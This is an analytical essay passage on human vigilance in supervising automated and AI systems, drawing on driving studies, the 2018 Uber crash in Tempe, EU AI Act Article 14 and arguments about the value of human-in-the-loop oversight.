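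If Hancock is right, vigilance may decline outside the laboratory too, because an employer who tells someone to watch a screen for two hours imposes the task just as an experimenter does. His argument suggests that vigilance is more likely to last in jobs where people have their own reasons to pay attention than in jobs where their only task is to wait for something to go wrong.

Most vigilance experiments show single items against a plain background. In 2014 Szalma, Hancock and two colleagues used a more natural task, a first-person video game in which observers moved through a three-dimensional scene. Detection stayed stable over the watch, although the observers still found the task stressful. The researchers concluded that whether detection declines in such a task depends on its details.

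Greenlee's drivers also moved through a scene in the first person, and their detection still declined, so movement alone does not prevent the decline. Hancock could reply that the drives were artificial. The drivers handed over their phones and watches, did not know exactly how long the drive would last, and looked for one kind of hazard on a straight road in fog.

Later evidence is harder to explain this way. When Greenlee and other colleagues compared manual driving with partial automation in a simulator, performance held steady in manual driving. With automation, drivers raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling hazards from safe vehicles. Both groups were in a simulator, so the artificial setting alone can't explain the difference. In another experiment, people drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads while responding to a detection task. Their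 responses slowed more over time with partial automation than in manual driving. But the signals were part of a test, so slower responses don't necessarily mean that these drivers would have missed a real hazard.

A designer has reason not to assume that a realistic job will keep people vigilant, given the driving results, or that their vigilance will decline, given Szalma's result.

### Choosing a design while the accounts conflict

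Suppose a designer has three options and no time for a trial. The invented figures below show the share of failures supervisors would catch under each theory of vigilance.

| Design | If the depletion account is right | If the underload account is right | Expected score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light watches | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Long, active watches | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |
| A mixture | 80% | 80% | 80% |

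Let p be the probability the designer gives to the depletion account, and assume for now that the underload account is the only alternative. The expected scores are then

short, light watches: 85p + 65(1 − p) = 65 + 20p

long, active watches: 60p + 85(1 − p) = 85 − 25p

mixture: 80.

Short, light watches beat the mixture only if 65 + 20p is more than 80, so p must be above 0.75. Long, active watches beat it only if p is below 0.20. A designer whose p is between 0.20 and 0.75 should choose the mixture, so two designers who disagree sharply about the theory could still agree on what to build.

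A designer who knew which account was right could catch 85% of failures whichever it was. If the two accounts are equally likely to be right, that is 5 points better than the mixture, or ten more failures caught out of every 200. Without a mixture, the best choice catches 75%, so the gain from knowing would be twice as large. A trial to settle the dispute is therefore most useful where no good compromise exists.

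If the designer can vary only the event rate, a rate halfway between two extremes might give a score halfway between theirs. With the figures above, it would catch 72.5% of failures under the depletion account and 75% under the underload account. Such a compromise can never beat the better of the two extremes, whatever the value of p, because its expected score is always the average of theirs. A mixture that scores the same under both accounts is worth using only if it catches more than about 74% of failures, which is the expected score of both extremes when p is 0.44 and the designer would otherwise be indifferent between them.

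Mixing rest and activity can provide more than half the benefit of each if the two alternate and a little of each brings most of its benefit. Supervisors who leave their post for ten minutes of rest and ten minutes of other work might get both benefits. Someone alone in the driver's seat of a moving car can't take either break, because a hazard could appear at any moment. A mixture also won't work if the added activity is demanding enough to use up what the rest restored.

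The calculation also assumes that only one account is right, but both could be partly right, as Mishler and Chen concluded from their driving experiment. The table would then need another column, in which both extremes might do badly. That would strengthen the case for a mixture, although their experiment tested occasional questions rather than a complete schedule of rest and activity.

### When a good detection rate misleads

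Measuring detection answers the sceptic only if the test covers the failures the supervisor will face. Suppose a test has 80 obvious failures and 20 silent ones. Supervisors catch 72 of the obvious failures (90%) and eight of the silent ones (40%), so the employer records a detection rate of 80%.

The employer then installs an automatic check that stops every obvious failure but no silent ones. The supervisors are as skilled and attentive as before, but only silent failures now reach them, and they catch 40% of those.

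An employer who knew only the two overall rates might reason that the check misses 20% of failures and people miss 20%, so both together miss 20% of 20%, or four in 100. In fact 12 in 100 get through. Multiplying the rates works only if the failures that escape the check are no harder for people than the rest. The correct calculation is

share missed by both = share the check misses × share of those that people miss.

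Here that is 20% × 60%, or 12%. The check stops 80 failures, but people would have caught 72 of them anyway, so it prevents only eight more. A check that stopped only the 20 silent failures would stop far fewer by itself but protect better, because people would then face 80 obvious failures and miss eight, instead of 12.

Even 40% may be optimistic. Once the check has removed four-fifths of the failures, failures are only a fifth as common in what the supervisor sees, and people become less willing to report targets when they are rare. The designer should therefore measure detection with the automatic checks on, using only failures that get past them.

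### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

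The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicyclist. With each change it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also could not anticipate that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

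The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases because many alarms were likely to be false. It also would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent, so at that point the design relied on the operator.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, so an operator who waited for the software to recognize an emergency could not have stopped in time. The operator was therefore an effective safeguard only if she was already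 watching the road.

The crash is poor evidence for a vigilance decrement. The video was playing for the whole trip, the operator looked down for nearly a third of it, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. It attributed her long distraction to complacency, which is typical when automation rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Underload theorists could add that having so little to do makes a phone tempting, but the NTSB's findings don't test that idea. The crash also exposes a limit of simulator studies, which may overstate how closely real supervisors watch. In Greenlee's study, the drivers could not watch a television show because the researchers had taken their phones.

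Uber had also removed other protections, which left more depending on the operator. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one because a new tablet made it easier to record events during the drive. The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague to notice if she stopped watching. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

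After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's automatic braking on during tests and let its own software brake to make a crash less severe. One can see the value of these changes without settling the dispute about vigilance. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, but that would not have helped here because the crash happened 19 minutes into a drive.

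### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much (INNOQ, *Article 14*). They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state (text reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal).

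Article 14 sets a required number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Organizations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

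None of this applies yet. The European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead.

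Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate or require providers to test how many failures supervisors catch. A regulator could argue that nobody can show that oversight is effective without such a test. A provider could answer that it complies because its display shows anomalies, its manual includes a warning against overreliance, and its stop button works, but all of that could be true of a system whose supervisors miss most silent failures.

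*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, questions how the duty to make people aware of overreliance could be enforced. It also argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does too little about the design and working conditions that lead people to rely on a system too much. Awareness may not change behaviour much either. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, described in the Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object on the road.

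### What a person adds besides detection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people generally can't provide the oversight that policies require. He thinks requiring it anyway makes flawed algorithms seem safe to use and shifts responsibility onto the staff who approve their output. He wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

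Spatola (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warning that oversight can become "procedural theater". In Spatola's research, people relied more on a system over time when it gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. Spatola wants public agencies to test whether people can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, the kind of test Article 14 leaves out.

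Defenders of a human in the loop can reply that people do more than detect problems. They also supply context, accept responsibility and have the authority to stop the system. Some of these contributions depend much more on sustained attention than others.

A person who supplies missing context needs to pay attention only to the case at hand. For example, a clerk who knows that an applicant's records were lost in a fire can correct a refusal that looks reasonable from the data, without having watched a screen for an hour beforehand.

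Exercising the authority to stop a system requires even less vigilance. Someone has to be able to halt it when a customer complains or an alarm sounds, and that person can do other work until then. But this helps only if somebody else has noticed the failure and the damage is slow enough for a phone call to make a difference, and neither was true in Tempe.

Accountability is a weaker reply. A named person can explain a decision and answer for it, but being responsible does not make them able to detect failures. The Straits Times column quotes Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The operator in Tempe could have put her phone away, so holding her partly responsible is reasonable. Blaming an attentive supervisor for missing a failure that most people in the same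 seat would also have missed would be much less fair.

The reply therefore gives good reasons to keep a person involved, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands. An employer who relies on someone to notice silent failures still has to show that the person actually notices them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* shares Green's doubts about present oversight but treats better oversight as essential. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers cannot list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release cannot replace supervision in use. They also warn that, because companies train AI systems partly on human feedback, a supervisor who approves bad actions without looking could help teach the next system that such actions are acceptable.

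### Safeguards that need no sustained watching

Some safeguards reduce reliance on the supervisor's attention. Limited permissions prevent the system from taking certain actions. Reversible actions let people undo the harm later. Safe stopping brings the system to a harmless state when a sensor, a rule or a person triggers it. Each safeguard still requires human work, but people can usually choose when to do it.

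| Safeguard | What people still have to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Decide in advance which actions are too dangerous to allow | The system does harm with an action it is allowed to take |
| Reversible actions | Find the failure before the harm becomes permanent | Injuries, leaked data, or mistakes that others have already acted on |
| Safe stopping | Define a trigger and a safe state, and tolerate some needless stops | The failure triggers nothing, or stopping is itself dangerous, as for an aircraft in flight |

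In the Tempe crash, these safeguards differed in value. Uber allowed its software to drive only on routes the company had mapped, but pedestrians also cross mapped roads. The harm could not be reversed. Automatic braking was the safeguard most likely to help, but Uber had restricted it because of false alarms. That concern had some basis, since needless hard braking can also cause crashes. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking may be technically reasonable, but objected that Uber had weakened this safeguard without making sure that others could take its place.

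For AI agents, reversibility is often easier to arrange. If an agent edits files and the old versions are kept for a month, a reviewer who misses a defect has other chances to find it. Suppose each review catches 40% of silent defects. Three independent reviews would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But a reviewer who didn't think to test a refund the first time probably won't think of it the third time. Using different reviewers or different methods of checking would come closer to 78% than having one person look three times.

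An employer can consider these safeguards and choose between the designs together by deciding how many missed failures would be acceptable. Suppose 20 harmful failures a year get past the automatic checks, and the invented detection rates apply to them.

| Design | Missed per year if depletion is right | Missed per year if underload is right |
|---|---|---|
| Short, light watches | 3 | 7 |
| Long, active watches | 8 | 3 |
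| A mixture | 4 | 4 |

If the employer can accept eight missed failures a year, any of the designs is safe enough, whichever account of vigilance is right. If the limit is five, only the mixture is acceptable under both accounts. If the limit is one, none of the designs is good enough under either account. Making the failures less harmful would help that employer more than further research on vigilance. If people could fully undo 15 of the 20 failures, however late they found them, only five would need catching in time. With the mixture, supervisors would miss one of those five on average, provided those five were no harder to spot than the rest.
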